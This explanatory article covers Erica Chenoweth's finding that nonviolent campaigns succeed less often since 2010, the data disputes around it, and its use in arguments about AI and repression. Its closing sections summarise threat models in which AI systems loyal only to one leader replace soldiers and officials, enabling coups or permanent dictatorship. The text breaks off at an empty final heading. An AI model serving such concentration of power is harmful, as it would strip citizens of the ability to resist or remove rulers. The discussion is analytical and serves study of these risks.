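# Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent resistance succeeds less often, and its use in arguments about AI and repression

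## How nonviolent campaigns are counted, and the first signs of decline (to 2017)

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that mass nonviolent campaigns against governments had become more common after 2010 but succeeded less often than in the five decades before. Such campaigns win largely when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying a ruler. People who write about AI use the finding because AI might let a ruler depend on fewer people and track opponents more closely. Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, the Nonviolent Action Lab, now has a project on AI and democracy movements.

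### What counts as a campaign, and as success

Nonviolent resistance, which scholars also call civil resistance, is struggle by unarmed people through protests, strikes, boycotts and other refusals to cooperate. Protests are only one of its methods, and Erica Chenoweth told PolicyCast, a Harvard Kennedy School podcast, that there is no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed on their own. Nonviolent resistance also differs from pacifism. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the 2008 article in which Maria Stephan and Chenoweth introduced their data, noted that the vast majority of participants had no principled commitment to nonviolence.

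Chenoweth's best-known figures cover maximalist campaigns, meaning mass campaigns to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. The count excludes reform campaigns of any size, including the American civil rights movement. A campaign may last only days, but it must involve a series of connected actions toward a political goal and have some discernible leadership, so a riot alone does not qualify.

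A campaign counts as a success only if it overthrows the government or wins territorial independence within a year of its peak. In Sudan in 2019, for example, a nonviolent movement toppled Omar al-Bashir's government. A campaign that wins significant concessions short of its goal, such as limited autonomy or a share of local power, counts as a limited success. All others count as failures, such as the 2011 movement against Bahrain's monarchy, which the government crushed. Chenoweth acknowledges that other scholars contest this definition, but defends it as the most reliable one for comparing cases. The definition doesn't cover what happens afterwards. In Egypt, for example, the 2011 uprising removed Hosni Mubarak, but military rule returned a year after his elected successor took office.

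### The data on 1900 to 2006

Stephan and Chenoweth began with a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, which they called NAVCO. Each entry is a whole campaign, listed under the country and year in which it peaked.

They compiled the nonviolent and armed campaigns differently. For nonviolent campaigns, they searched the scholarly literature, checked each case against encyclopedias and case studies, and then asked experts whether the cases belonged and which ones were missing. For armed campaigns, they relied mainly on an existing database of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Many movements used both nonviolent and violent methods, as the African National Congress did in South Africa, and they classed a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence. The 2008 article's rules on outcomes also differed slightly from later ones. It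 allowed two years from a campaign's end for its goal to come about, and it counted campaigns still under way in 2006 as failures, including West Papua's campaign against Indonesian rule, which began in 1964.

Nonviolent campaigns had succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) made this two-to-one advantage famous in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a book with the same title as the article.

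Stephan and Chenoweth named the main weakness of their list of campaigns in 2008. A nonviolent movement that the police break up in its first weeks may go unrecorded in the literature, whereas a war that kills a thousand people is usually recorded. The list may therefore include too few nonviolent failures, and the experts they consulted could add only the cases they knew of.

Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, measured how much this might matter. He reran the book's eight main regressions, which estimate the effect of nonviolence while controlling for factors such as population size and the regime's use of violence, and got the same numbers. But in three of the eight models, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant by itself. The book had marked those estimates as highly significant, with a footnote explaining that the marks referred to nonviolence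 and the number of participants taken together. Dworschak then added simulated nonviolent failures to the most demanding model that did show a significant effect, which covers only 134 campaigns because data are missing for the others. One extra failure was usually enough to make the result insignificant even at the loose 10 percent threshold.

Those models may underestimate the effect of nonviolence because they hold the number of participants constant, and nonviolence is supposed to work by attracting more of them. When Dworschak removed that variable, the book's result was less sensitive to failed campaigns missing from the data, though it was still sensitive to unmeasured factors. He does not conclude that nonviolence fails or that violence works better.

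In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) concluded that some results in Chenoweth and Stephan's book were misreported in ways that favored its argument, and that the data do not support a strong, unconditional advantage for nonviolence. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they posted a working paper, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects* as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

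Most of this dispute is about whether nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than armed ones. The later claim of decline compares recent nonviolent campaigns with earlier ones, so it could be true even if the two-to-one advantage were not. The missing failures affect both claims. If early failures went unrecorded more often than recent ones, the old success rate is too high and some of the apparent decline comes from better records.

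### How a nonviolent campaign wins

Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than armed ones partly because more people can take part. Someone who could never join a guerrilla band, for moral or physical reasons, can still stay home from work. Nonviolent campaigns therefore tend to be larger and to draw on more parts of society.

Size matters because a broad movement has more ways to reach people in a ruler's pillars of support, the groups whose cooperation keeps the ruler in power, such as soldiers, police, officials, business owners and state media. It can also make it harder for them to stay loyal. In South Africa, Chenoweth recounts, many white business owners voiced support for the anti-apartheid movement after waves of Black-led strikes and boycotts, together with international sanctions. Members of a pillar defect when they refuse orders or withdraw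 cooperation. Defecting is safer when the movement is unarmed, because a soldier who surrenders to insurgents risks being killed by them as well as punished by the regime.

A ruler can respond to protests with force, but repression may backfire by winning the protesters sympathy and recruits. When it does, the regime's supporters also quarrel among themselves, and foreign governments may impose sanctions. Stephan and Chenoweth add that backfire is more likely when the protesters do not hit back and audiences at home and abroad learn that they did not.

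In Serbia in 2000, for example, young activists led a movement against President Slobodan Milošević that used protest and organized noncooperation. Police ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators. An officer given such an order has to weigh the political and personal consequences of killing unarmed people, which look worse than those of firing on insurgents. Once the police refused, the government could no longer back its threats with force. Had they obeyed, the killings could have brought more people onto the streets and divided the government's own supporters. The later argument about AI concerns this reliance on people to carry out a ruler's orders.

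The statistical support for this account is uneven. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that defections by security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. Such defections, defined as large-scale breakdowns of obedience, occurred in about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones. But when they tested whether nonviolent methods made defection more likely, they found no significant effect. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that their measure was too strict because it missed officials and other civilians who changed sides, as happened in many of the Eastern European revolutions of 1989.

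Backfire needs a similar qualification, since it happens but a movement cannot count on it. Under a violent crackdown, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as armed ones to succeed fully, but repression did not help either kind. In the book's fullest models, which Dworschak reproduces, violent repression is associated with a clearly lower chance of success.

Chenoweth later drew the "3.5 percent rule" from the same data. It holds that a government is likely to fall once 3.5 percent of the population actively takes part in a campaign. In Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth explains that the figure is not in the book and that they first presented it in a 2013 talk. It is a rule of thumb about past campaigns, not a guarantee. Bahrain's uprising passed the mark and failed, while other campaigns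 have won with fewer people.

### The first reports of decline

In a short policy brief, *The Rise of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2016) reported a "puzzling sudden decline" in the effectiveness of nonviolent resistance since 2010. There were many campaigns in this period, however, and Chenoweth wrote in the magazine Diplomatic Courier the same year that well over 50 new major nonviolent uprisings had begun since 2010.

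The following year Chenoweth examined the puzzle in a paper, "Trends in Nonviolent Resistance and State Response". According to *Nonviolent Resistance and Government Repression*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the paper, nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than half the time on average between 1940 and 2010, but their success rate dropped markedly from 2010 to 2016.

Chenoweth rejected the explanation that nonviolent campaigns were succeeding less often because regimes had become more brutal. The share of nonviolent campaigns that met with some form of lethal violence did rise, from 80 percent between 1900 and 2006 to 92 percent from 2007 on. But mass killings, the extreme case, occurred in 23 percent of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, compared with 68 percent of violent ones, and had become rarer in the last few years. The rise from 80 to 92 percent is also a weak explanation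 for a sudden drop in success. Lethal violence was already the usual response throughout the twentieth century, when many deaths probably went unreported, and the later period starts three years before the decline.

Chenoweth suggested that regimes had learned to repress more subtly, with "more politically savvy" responses. Governments had seen nonviolent movements bring down their peers and now took them seriously as a threat. The paper sorts these responses into three kinds, which correspond fairly closely to the steps by which campaigns win.

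| What the regime tries to do | Methods | What this works against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep elites loyal | Pay off the inner circle; co-opt opponents; punish accused defectors brutally and in public | Defection |
| Suppress or undermine the movement | Use violence against dissidents or their associates; mobilize the regime's own supporters; plant plain-clothes police and provocateurs; enlist paramilitaries and militias; infiltrate and watch the movement; outlaw conduct that used to be legal; load civic groups with administrative and financial burdens | Participation and nonviolent discipline |
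| Keep the support of the public and other observers | Blame foreigners; call opponents terrorists, traitors, coup plotters or communists; hide information through censorship and spin; remove foreign journalists | Backfire |

A provocateur who gets protesters to fight the police removes one condition for backfire, and a censor who keeps the footage off the air removes the other. Most of these methods are old, though. Dictators paid off generals and planted informers long before 2010. The list can explain a decline only if regimes began using such methods more often or more skillfully, which Chenoweth suggested as a possibility. Surveillance is part of one of the fourteen entries, and nothing on the list requires advanced technology.

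The paper attributed the decline partly to regimes and partly to the movements themselves. Many new groups had taken up nonviolent methods, and more of them may have lacked the skill to use those methods well. More of the mainly nonviolent movements since 2010 also had a violent flank, a minority that destroyed property, fought in the streets or used lethal force. Governments had also become better at keeping their security forces from defecting, the change that bears most directly on later arguments about AI.

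The paper drew on an early version of a broader dataset. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project*, by Chenoweth and Kang, describes the finished version, which covers 2,734 episodes from 1955 to 2018, including campaigns for reform. It is meant to include every episode in English-language sources that lasted over a week and involved at least a thousand people. That rule should capture more obscure failures than a search for well-known campaigns would. Because the same rule applies to earlier decades, a change of method cannot easily account for the whole fall in success rates. The dataset still depends on what the English-language press reported at the time.

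The decline reached a wider public in a simpler form, as a fall in the success rate from about 70 percent in the 1990s to about 30 percent in 2010 to 2017. Sojourners' *Why Today's Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful*, an April 2020 magazine article, gives these figures and attributes them to Chenoweth. The 1990s were the high point for nonviolent campaigns. Measured against the 1940 to 2010 average of just over 50 percent, the drop is closer to 20 points than to 40. The Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated in about 90 percent of cases since 2010, but that figure covers a different set of movements and is not comparable with the others.

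The starting date is less settled than these comparisons suggest. Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (2022) uses updated campaign data and dates the decline in nonviolent success from 2001. If that is right, the decline began before the rise of social media and well before any government had AI that could pick out faces in a crowd.

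## The 2020 article: its figures and its explanation

In 2017 Chenoweth attributed the decline partly to regimes and partly to the movements themselves. In "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance", published in the Journal of Democracy in July 2020, Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements. What may have been the largest wave of mass nonviolent movements against governments in recorded history took place in 2019, but the pandemic had interrupted most of these movements by the time the article appeared.

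### The record from 1900 to 2019

Chenoweth counted 628 maximalist campaigns between 1900 and 2019, combining an updated NAVCO list with the Major Episodes of Contention data. Of these, 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent resistance and 303 involved organized armed resistance. In 2010–19, 96 nonviolent campaigns began, more than in any earlier decade and up from the previous record of 60 in 2000–09. Armed campaigns had become less common since the 1970s.

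Chenoweth suggests several reasons for the growth. More people see nonviolent resistance as legitimate and effective, and more expect governments to respect human rights. Many democracies have slid toward authoritarian rule, which gives people new reasons to resist. The internet makes it easier to learn of campaigns that would once have gone unreported. Since the Soviet Union broke up, fewer foreign governments have been willing to arm would-be rebels.

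By the end of 2019, 565 of the 628 campaigns had ended, with these results:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Armed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

These averages cover 120 years, and the rates changed a lot over that time. From the 1960s until about 2010, nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than 40 percent of the time, with a peak of 65 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010, nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less than 34 percent of the time and armed campaigns only 8 percent. Nonviolent campaigns have therefore been about four times as likely to succeed as armed ones since 2010, compared with twice as likely over the whole period, even though their own success rate fell.

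How far the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell also depends on which earlier decade is used for comparison. The rate fell by more than 30 percentage points from its peak in the 1990s, but may have fallen by less than 10 from the weakest decade between 1960 and 2010.

### Three explanations that Chenoweth doubts

Chenoweth begins with explanations outside the movements, such as the possibility that today's regimes may be more entrenched. The governments of Belarus, Iran, Russia, Syria, Turkey and Venezuela have survived repeated challenges by keeping local allies loyal, jailing prominent opponents and finding powerful friends abroad. Chenoweth objects that observers tend to judge a regime's strength after they know whether it survived. Many thought Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan could not be removed until a nonviolent movement toppled it, and then concluded that it had been weak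 all along. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile and the communist governments of Poland and East Germany had also looked secure before they fell.

That objection shows that survival alone is poor evidence of a regime's strength, but regimes may still be harder to remove than they used to be. Testing this would require a measure of each regime's strength before it was challenged, which the article does not include.

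Governments may also have learned from other rulers' defeats, as Chenoweth had suggested in 2017. Infiltration, the article's main example, lets governments divide a movement and provoke it into violence before it has built broad support. Chenoweth gives no evidence against this explanation. They conclude that states may have become better at suppressing nonviolent resistance, and criticize only "the two structural arguments", about entrenched regimes and American policy. In the abstract, they list savvier state responses as one cause of the decline. However, Chenoweth gives learning by regimes less weight than changes in the movements.

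The argument about American policy is that the United States has retreated from promoting democracy, a retreat that sped up after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Chenoweth cites the sociologist Daniel Ritter, who argued that autocrats with democratic patrons had to appear to respect human rights. Egypt's army, for example, depended on foreign aid in 2011 and knew that its patrons were watching. Chenoweth replies that the United States helped install many autocrats itself, including Pinochet, and that patrons have less control over their allies than the argument implies. They write that participation and defections have historically mattered much more than foreign governments. The timing also fits the argument poorly, because success rates had been falling for years before 2016.

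Other scholars give foreign pressure more weight. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, argues that after the Cold War this pressure made it harder for unpopular regimes to repress protesters. More recently, violent governments have faced less of it because the United States and its partners have been less willing or less able to apply it. On this view, the movements of the 1990s succeeded partly because conditions were unusually good, and some decline in success rates was likely once those conditions ended.

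### Four changes in the movements

Chenoweth finds four changes in the campaigns themselves the most compelling explanation for the decline in success. One is that campaigns have become smaller. Average peak participation was about 2 percent of a country's population in the 1980s and 2.7 percent in the 1990s, but only 1.3 percent since 2010. The average had been shrinking since the 2000s, although some recent crowds were enormous, as in Venezuela in 2017 and 2019. A smaller movement usually has fewer ties to the regime's pillars of support.

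Movements have also come to rely too much on mass demonstrations, which are easier to organize at short notice than general strikes or mass civil disobedience but disrupt the economy less. The article gives no figures for this change. Chenoweth told PolicyCast that the vast majority of successful nonviolent movements since 1900 combined demonstrations with many other methods, but could not recall the exact breakdown. This supports the advice to use several methods but does not show that movements have been using fewer of them.

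The third change, which Chenoweth thinks is very possibly related, is digital organizing, especially through social media. It can bring thousands of people onto the streets within days, without any organization behind them. But the resulting movements are worse at planning, negotiating, agreeing on goals and keeping up pressure.

In a three-sentence passage, Chenoweth describes digital surveillance as a drawback of organizing online. "Easier communication also means easier surveillance," Chenoweth writes, because those in power can use the same technology to monitor, single out and suppress dissidents. Autocrats also use it to rally their supporters and spread propaganda. Chenoweth does not treat surveillance as a separate cause of the decline or estimate its effect, and the article does not mention AI.

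Researchers now have better data for testing the claim about weak organization. Vullers, Bakken and colleagues (2026), in *(Un)organized protest*, recorded which formal organizations took part in 32,131 protest events in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean between 1990 and 2017, so researchers can compare the outcomes of protests with and without such organizations.

The last change is that more movements have violent flanks. Between 30 and 35 percent of nonviolent campaigns had one from the 1970s until 2010, and more than half did in 2010–19. Chenoweth argues that even limited violence, such as street fighting with the police, tends to bring indiscriminate repression and makes it harder to present the victims as innocent. In terms of the earlier theory, such violence makes backfire less likely. Chenoweth and Shay also found that incidental violence had become more common in recent nonviolent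 campaigns.

Based on this diagnosis, Chenoweth advises activists to plan, train and build coalitions before calling people onto the streets. Chenoweth also advises them to try to make the movement larger and more diverse without losing momentum, avoid relying only on digital organizing, and prepare to stay united and disciplined under pressure.

Chenoweth thought the pandemic might even help nonviolent movements, since lockdowns gave organizers time to plan and pushed them toward methods other than marches. In February 2020, for example, striking hospital workers in Hong Kong forced the government to close all but three of its border checkpoints with mainland China.

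### Do these changes explain the decline?

Chenoweth relies mainly on timing, noting that success fell as campaigns became smaller and more often had violent flanks, but does not estimate in the article how much each change contributed. Crowd size fits the timing best, because crowds began shrinking in the 2000s and Chenoweth and Shay later dated the decline in success from 2001. Violent flanks became more common only after 2010, so they may have deepened the decline but could hardly have started it.

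The four changes may also result partly from more skillful government repression, rather than from weakness in the movements themselves. Fewer people join a movement if the police arrest its organizers or employers fire anyone who takes part. A movement may rely on demonstrations because the state has broken the unions that could have called a strike. Some violent flanks begin with government agents. Chenoweth writes that regimes have learned to infiltrate movements and that they often do so to provoke violence.

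To separate the two, researchers would need to know the order of events in each campaign, such as whether crowds shrank before or after a crackdown. Chenoweth and Shay's dataset would help with part of this, since it records participation and repression year by year for 389 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2013. But yearly records would miss much of what happens in a campaign that lasts only weeks.

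The success rate of armed campaigns also fell, to 8 percent, and too many marches or too much reliance on social media cannot be the reason. Much of this decline must have separate causes, because armed campaigns had been succeeding less often since the 1970s, while nonviolent success was still rising toward its peak in the 1990s. Stronger regimes would explain why both kinds of campaign now fail more often, but not why their success rates moved in opposite directions before then.

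One likely cause of the decline in armed campaigns' success is the loss of American and Soviet support after the Cold War, though that came too late to start the decline. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021) suggests causes that go back further. Governments have gained an ever larger advantage in weapons, and some armies now train soldiers to overcome their reluctance to kill. The poor record of armed campaigns since 2010 is therefore only weak evidence that regimes have become stronger.

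### More campaigns and a lower success rate

The number of successes can rise even as the success rate falls. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 60 nonviolent campaigns begun in 2000–09 succeeded, as did 34 percent of the 96 begun in 2010–19. The success rate would have fallen by 16 points, but the number of successes would have risen from 30 to about 33.

In this illustration, nonviolent resistance need not have become less effective for any given movement. Sixty of the later campaigns could have been as strong as the earlier ones, with 30 succeeding, while the other 36 had little chance of success and only three succeeded. If those 36 also drew smaller crowds, the same change in the mix of campaigns could also explain the fall in average participation.

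One reason to expect such a change is that social media lets people launch a campaign before they have built an organization. Groups that might once have found a foreign sponsor and taken up arms may also now protest instead. Onken and colleagues cite research by Dahl and others suggesting that movements choose their methods partly by their chances of success, so those with broad support tend to choose nonviolence. If nonviolence has since become the usual choice, movements with narrower support may be choosing it too. Better news coverage could also account for some of the additional campaigns, if similar ones went unrecorded in earlier decades.

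The number of wins is uncertain because the overall success rates leave out campaigns that had not ended. Fifteen nonviolent campaigns began in 2019, and 24 others were still under way at the end of that year. The article does not specify how many of the fifteen had ended by then, so up to 39 may have been unfinished.

If all 39 unfinished campaigns were among the 96 that began in 2010–19, only 57 of the 96 had ended, and a 34 percent success rate would mean that about 19 had succeeded. About half of the unfinished campaigns would then have to succeed for the decade's final rate to reach 40 percent. Later data make that look unlikely. In "Can Nonviolent Resistance Survive COVID-19?" (2022), which used a version of the dataset extended to 2021, Chenoweth reported that success rates for nonviolent maximalist campaigns were at their lowest in more than a century.

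### Criticism of the data

In 2015 the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq identified some campaigns missing from the original list, including thirteen in South America. According to Dworschak, eleven of the thirteen were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth acknowledged that the first version had missed some cases, but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria. Omissions like these inflate the earlier success rate and so make the decline look larger than it was.

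In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, Anisin (2020) objected to dividing campaigns into violent and nonviolent. He added cases he thought were missing, extended the data back to 1800 and sorted the campaigns into four categories. Purely nonviolent campaigns succeeded 48 percent of the time and fully violent ones 30 percent. Campaigns with unarmed violence, such as rioting and stone-throwing, succeeded 61 percent of the time, and those that used violence in reaction to state violence 60 percent. If these comparisons are sound, violent flanks are a poor explanation for the decline.

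Onken and colleagues doubt that campaigns with some violence are more successful. Anisin had put Madagascar's campaign of 1991–93 in the unarmed-violence category, although protesters threw rocks in only 2 percent of its 147 recorded events. Large movements are more likely to win, but they are also more likely to include some rioting and to have the press report it. Size could therefore explain why campaigns with some violence appear more successful. Onken and colleagues cite several studies in which riots or other protest violence reduced participation or the chances of success. They also note that Anisin classified the campaigns himself, whereas Chenoweth and Stephan had outside experts review their classifications.

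They agree with Anisin, however, that simply dividing campaigns into violent and nonviolent leaves out a great deal. Guerrillas also use nonviolent methods, such as redistributing land to win popular support. Ben Case, whose book *Street Rebellion* is quoted in Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success* (2025), similarly argues that the data compare armed struggle with civilian struggle, not violent tactics with nonviolent ones.

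The 2020 article's figures support this, since about 40 percent of its nonviolent campaigns had a violent flank. A more direct test of Chenoweth's explanation would compare, decade by decade, the success rates of nonviolent campaigns with and without violent flanks, but the article does not give those rates. Violent flanks would be a strong candidate for the main cause of the decline if campaigns without them had kept their old success rate after 2010, but could not be the main cause if the rate for those campaigns had fallen just as far.

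### Criticism of the success measure

Chenoweth's definition of success, which covers outcomes only up to a year after a campaign's peak, is also open to dispute. Onken and colleagues would also consider how free a country is years later and how many people died in the campaign. Algeria's war of independence from France, for example, counts as a success, though it killed hundreds of thousands of people. Onken and colleagues concede that there is no simple way to weigh those deaths against independence.

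The definition of success could exaggerate the decline by making recent campaigns look worse than earlier ones if governments have become more willing to make concessions in order to survive. The article reports limited successes for the whole period since 1900, but not by decade. In Chile, the 2019 protests forced the government to negotiate but did not bring it down. As Thaler recounts, Gabriel Boric, a former student leader, later became president. The far-right José Antonio Kast has since replaced him.

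The definition could also make recent campaigns look better than they were. Chenoweth told the People Power Politics Podcast that over the past decade more democratic breakthroughs had ended in a return to autocracy. They gave Egypt and Tunisia as examples. Tunisia's revolution of 2010–11 removed a dictator, but much of what it won has since been reversed. If only lasting changes counted as successes, the recent decline would probably be steeper.

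## How the finding became an argument about AI and lasting dictatorship (2021–2026)

The 2020 article did not mention AI. A year later, two researchers at the US Institute of Peace explained how AI might weaken nonviolent resistance, and by 2025 Chenoweth was also describing AI as part of the problem.

### Easier surveillance and rarer defection

Cebul and Pinckney (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action*, argue that new technology helps rulers in two ways. One is that it makes people's lives more "legible" to the state, meaning easier to observe and interpret. Movements need places where people can talk without the government listening, such as the East German churches that fostered peace protests in the 1980s. As conversation moves online, software can detect signs of a coming protest, so the authorities can act before it starts. In Chengdu, China, officials who learned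 of plans for a Saturday demonstration extended the working week through the weekend.

The other is that defection becomes rarer. Soldiers and police are more likely to refuse orders they think excessive, as many police officers in Belarus did in 2020 when told to use deadly force on peaceful protesters. A regime that stops protests early seldom has to give such orders. Automation also lets a small group of specialists do the watching and censoring that once took large numbers of police and informants, and a ruler can check the loyalty of a small group more easily.

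Cebul and Pinckney support this with case studies of China and Russia rather than success rates. No mobilization had threatened China's regime since 1989, but China built most of its camera network only in the decade before they wrote, so AI cannot explain the absence of such mobilization for most of that period. Russia, which had weaker digital tools, had to arrest thousands of demonstrators in early 2021. The contrast fits their theory, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

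### Chenoweth's change of emphasis

In February 2025, Chenoweth's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* reported on a workshop that brought activists, social scientists and technologists to Harvard. The introduction attributes the decline of democracy movements "at least in part" to changing technology, which has let autocratic governments keep the advantages of new inventions for themselves. It cites Chenoweth's unpublished book manuscript, "The End of People Power", for this claim.

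That April Chenoweth gave a keynote with the same title at a conference hosted by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. After warning the audience that they knew very little about AI, Chenoweth described four strategies that governments now use against mass movements:

- **Preventing defection.** Governments teach recruits that friendly protesters are agents of a foreign enemy, pay off insiders, purge officers they doubt, and divide the security forces so that one unit's defection does not spread.
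- **Winning the information war.** They take over or crush news outlets, spread propaganda, watch opponents and shut down the internet. Myanmar's military rulers restored access when they wanted news of their atrocities to frighten people, then cut it again before anyone could organize.
- **Selective repression.** They jail a few people on charges such as terrorism, and avoid public brutality that might backfire.
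- **Divide and rule.** They infiltrate movements, provoke them into indiscipline and turn social groups against each other.

Many of these methods were already in Chenoweth's 2017 paper. The new emphasis is on technology and on governments working together in what Chenoweth calls an "autocratic alliance". Chenoweth says technology has played a part in all four strategies but that governments use AI mainly in the last three. AI therefore has the smallest role in the first strategy, preventing defection, which matters most to the argument about lasting dictatorship.

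Chenoweth infers that campaigns are failing more often because of a global cause, which is that governments have become better at defeating mass movements in general. The main evidence is that armed campaigns are failing more often too. If only nonviolent campaigns were, the fault might lie in nonviolent methods. Data that Chenoweth and Sooyeon Kang were preparing to publish show that reform movements, such as labor and environmental campaigns, have also been defeated more often over the past couple of decades.

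In Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth recalls wondering whether success rates had fallen only because there were so many more nonviolent campaigns. The same comparison with armed campaigns helped Chenoweth reject this simpler explanation, because armed campaigns had also become less effective even though there were fewer of them.

This is a fair reason to doubt that the growing number of campaigns explains everything. It is weaker evidence that governments have improved, because armed campaigns' success began declining decades earlier. It also doesn't show that technology is the cause, since better-paid officers or more helpful foreign allies could help governments defeat both kinds of campaign. Chenoweth also reports a fall in defections, which would be more direct evidence, but neither the keynote nor the magazine gives a rate.

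Chenoweth still holds the 2020 explanation. Harvard Magazine lists both reliance on street protests and the actions of regimes among the causes. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, repeats the article's account of the four changes in the movements. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, a commentary on a 2025 summit held by Chenoweth's lab, also gives Chenoweth's view that movements depend too much on street protests and digital organizing.

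The same commentary calls the book forthcoming, and Chenoweth's Harvard Kennedy School faculty page describes it as a current project. Until it is published, other researchers cannot check how much of the decline Chenoweth attributes to technology, or why.

### Newer figures and the 90 percent claim

Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) report in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* that 91 of 199 nonviolent maximalist campaigns (46 percent) succeeded between 1990 and 2020. This newer count does not settle the trend in success rates, because it averages the very successful 1990s with the much weaker 2010s and stops before the years in which AI advanced fastest.

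They do describe several recent victories. In Bangladesh in 2024, the government killed hundreds of protesters, but the killings backfired and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country. Youth-led protests also brought down governments in Nepal and Madagascar in 2025, though rioters burned Nepal's parliament and Madagascar's government finally fell to a military coup. In Tanzania, by contrast, a crackdown after the 2025 election killed more than a thousand people. These cases show that uprisings can still remove governments, but they don't show how often this happens.

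The Nonviolent Action Lab says that 90 percent of democracy movements since 2010 have been defeated. That implies a success rate of roughly 10 percent, far below the 2020 article's figure of just under 34 percent for nonviolent campaigns. The Lab does not give a source for its figure, list the movements or define defeat, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

More failures since 2019 could hardly explain the difference. A low estimate based on the 2020 article is that 19 of the 96 nonviolent campaigns begun in 2010–19 succeeded. Even on that estimate, the success rate would fall to 10 percent only if another 94 campaigns had begun since then and all had failed. That is almost as many as began in the whole of the 2010s, the busiest decade on record, and at least one recent campaign, the Bangladeshi uprising, succeeded. The Lab is probably counting a different set of movements or using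 a stricter test of success, such as whether democracy followed. The 34 percent figure is the better one to cite because Chenoweth has published the definitions behind it.

### The case for movements using AI

Chenoweth argues that movements should respond to the decline by adopting AI too. In the keynote, they suggest using it to map a ruler's pillars of support and find weak points, spot security threats, draft messages and legal documents, and test plans before anyone takes risks in the street. In their example from Russia, activists used an algorithm to search footage from polling stations after a 2018 election and found hundreds of cases of ballot stuffing. According to the workshop report, the government then stopped releasing such footage.

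The example also shows how easily a government can take back such an advantage. Chenoweth also warns that an activist who types a plan into a commercial chatbot may be handing it to a company with no commitment to human rights. An AI adviser would have to learn mostly from the campaigns of the past 125 years, and Chenoweth is unsure their lessons still apply. In *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop*, Chenoweth adds that the most advanced AI belongs to very large, lightly regulated companies, whose aims may conflict with those of the movements using it.

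Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026), in *AI for Democracy Movements*, report on another workshop, held in December 2025. Most participants thought that rejecting AI altogether would put movements further behind, but they agreed that it cannot replace personal relationships. The group planned to begin rigorously evaluating promising tools in fall 2026. The case for adoption therefore rests so far on plausible uses and a few examples rather than on evidence that AI helps movements win.

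### The argument about lasting dictatorship

Writers on AI risk have a larger worry, which is entrenchment, or lock-in: a regime could become so hard to remove that it lasts indefinitely. Combined with Chenoweth's finding, their argument runs as follows:

1. Mass uprisings, a main way out of dictatorship, now fail more often than they did.
2. Surveillance is part of the reason.
3. AI makes surveillance cheaper, and could replace soldiers and police who might refuse orders.
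4. Uprisings may therefore stop working, and a dictatorship that also survived its other dangers could last indefinitely.

Chenoweth's recent work supports the first two steps and the part about surveillance in the third, but it does not predict permanent dictatorship. The keynote ends with the hope of a new wave of democracy, and its advice to movements assumes they can still win.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes the point about soldiers in the 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be." An autocracy that used AI instead would not have those limits. Truex quotes the main passage in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*

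Two papers from 2025 extend the point beyond soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could reduce this need. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader could seize or keep power with very few helpers by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader.

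*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, takes the argument furthest. It considers a totalitarian regime that dominates much of the world and lasts for centuries or longer. Totalitarian regimes have fallen because of foreign enemies, resistance at home or trouble over the succession. AI might remove all three threats by giving one state a decisive military advantage, detecting resistance early, and pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death. The article's highly simplified calculation puts the chance of such a long-lasting regime below 1 percent.

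These four arguments are about why rulers need people and what might remove those rulers from power. All four could be right even if uprisings still succeeded as often as they did in the 1990s.

The texts that do cite the 2020 article use it for different purposes. Cebul and Pinckney cite it only to show that nonviolent campaigns are common, while Cebul's 2025 paper uses it to explain why they succeed less often. Chenoweth and Cebul cite it for the general advantage that governments have had over mass movements. Chenoweth and colleagues cite it in 2026 for "the increasing technological sophistication of autocrats". The article is weak support for that claim because it has only three sentences about digital surveillance, but they also cite a review of research on digital repression.

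### Does the argument hold?

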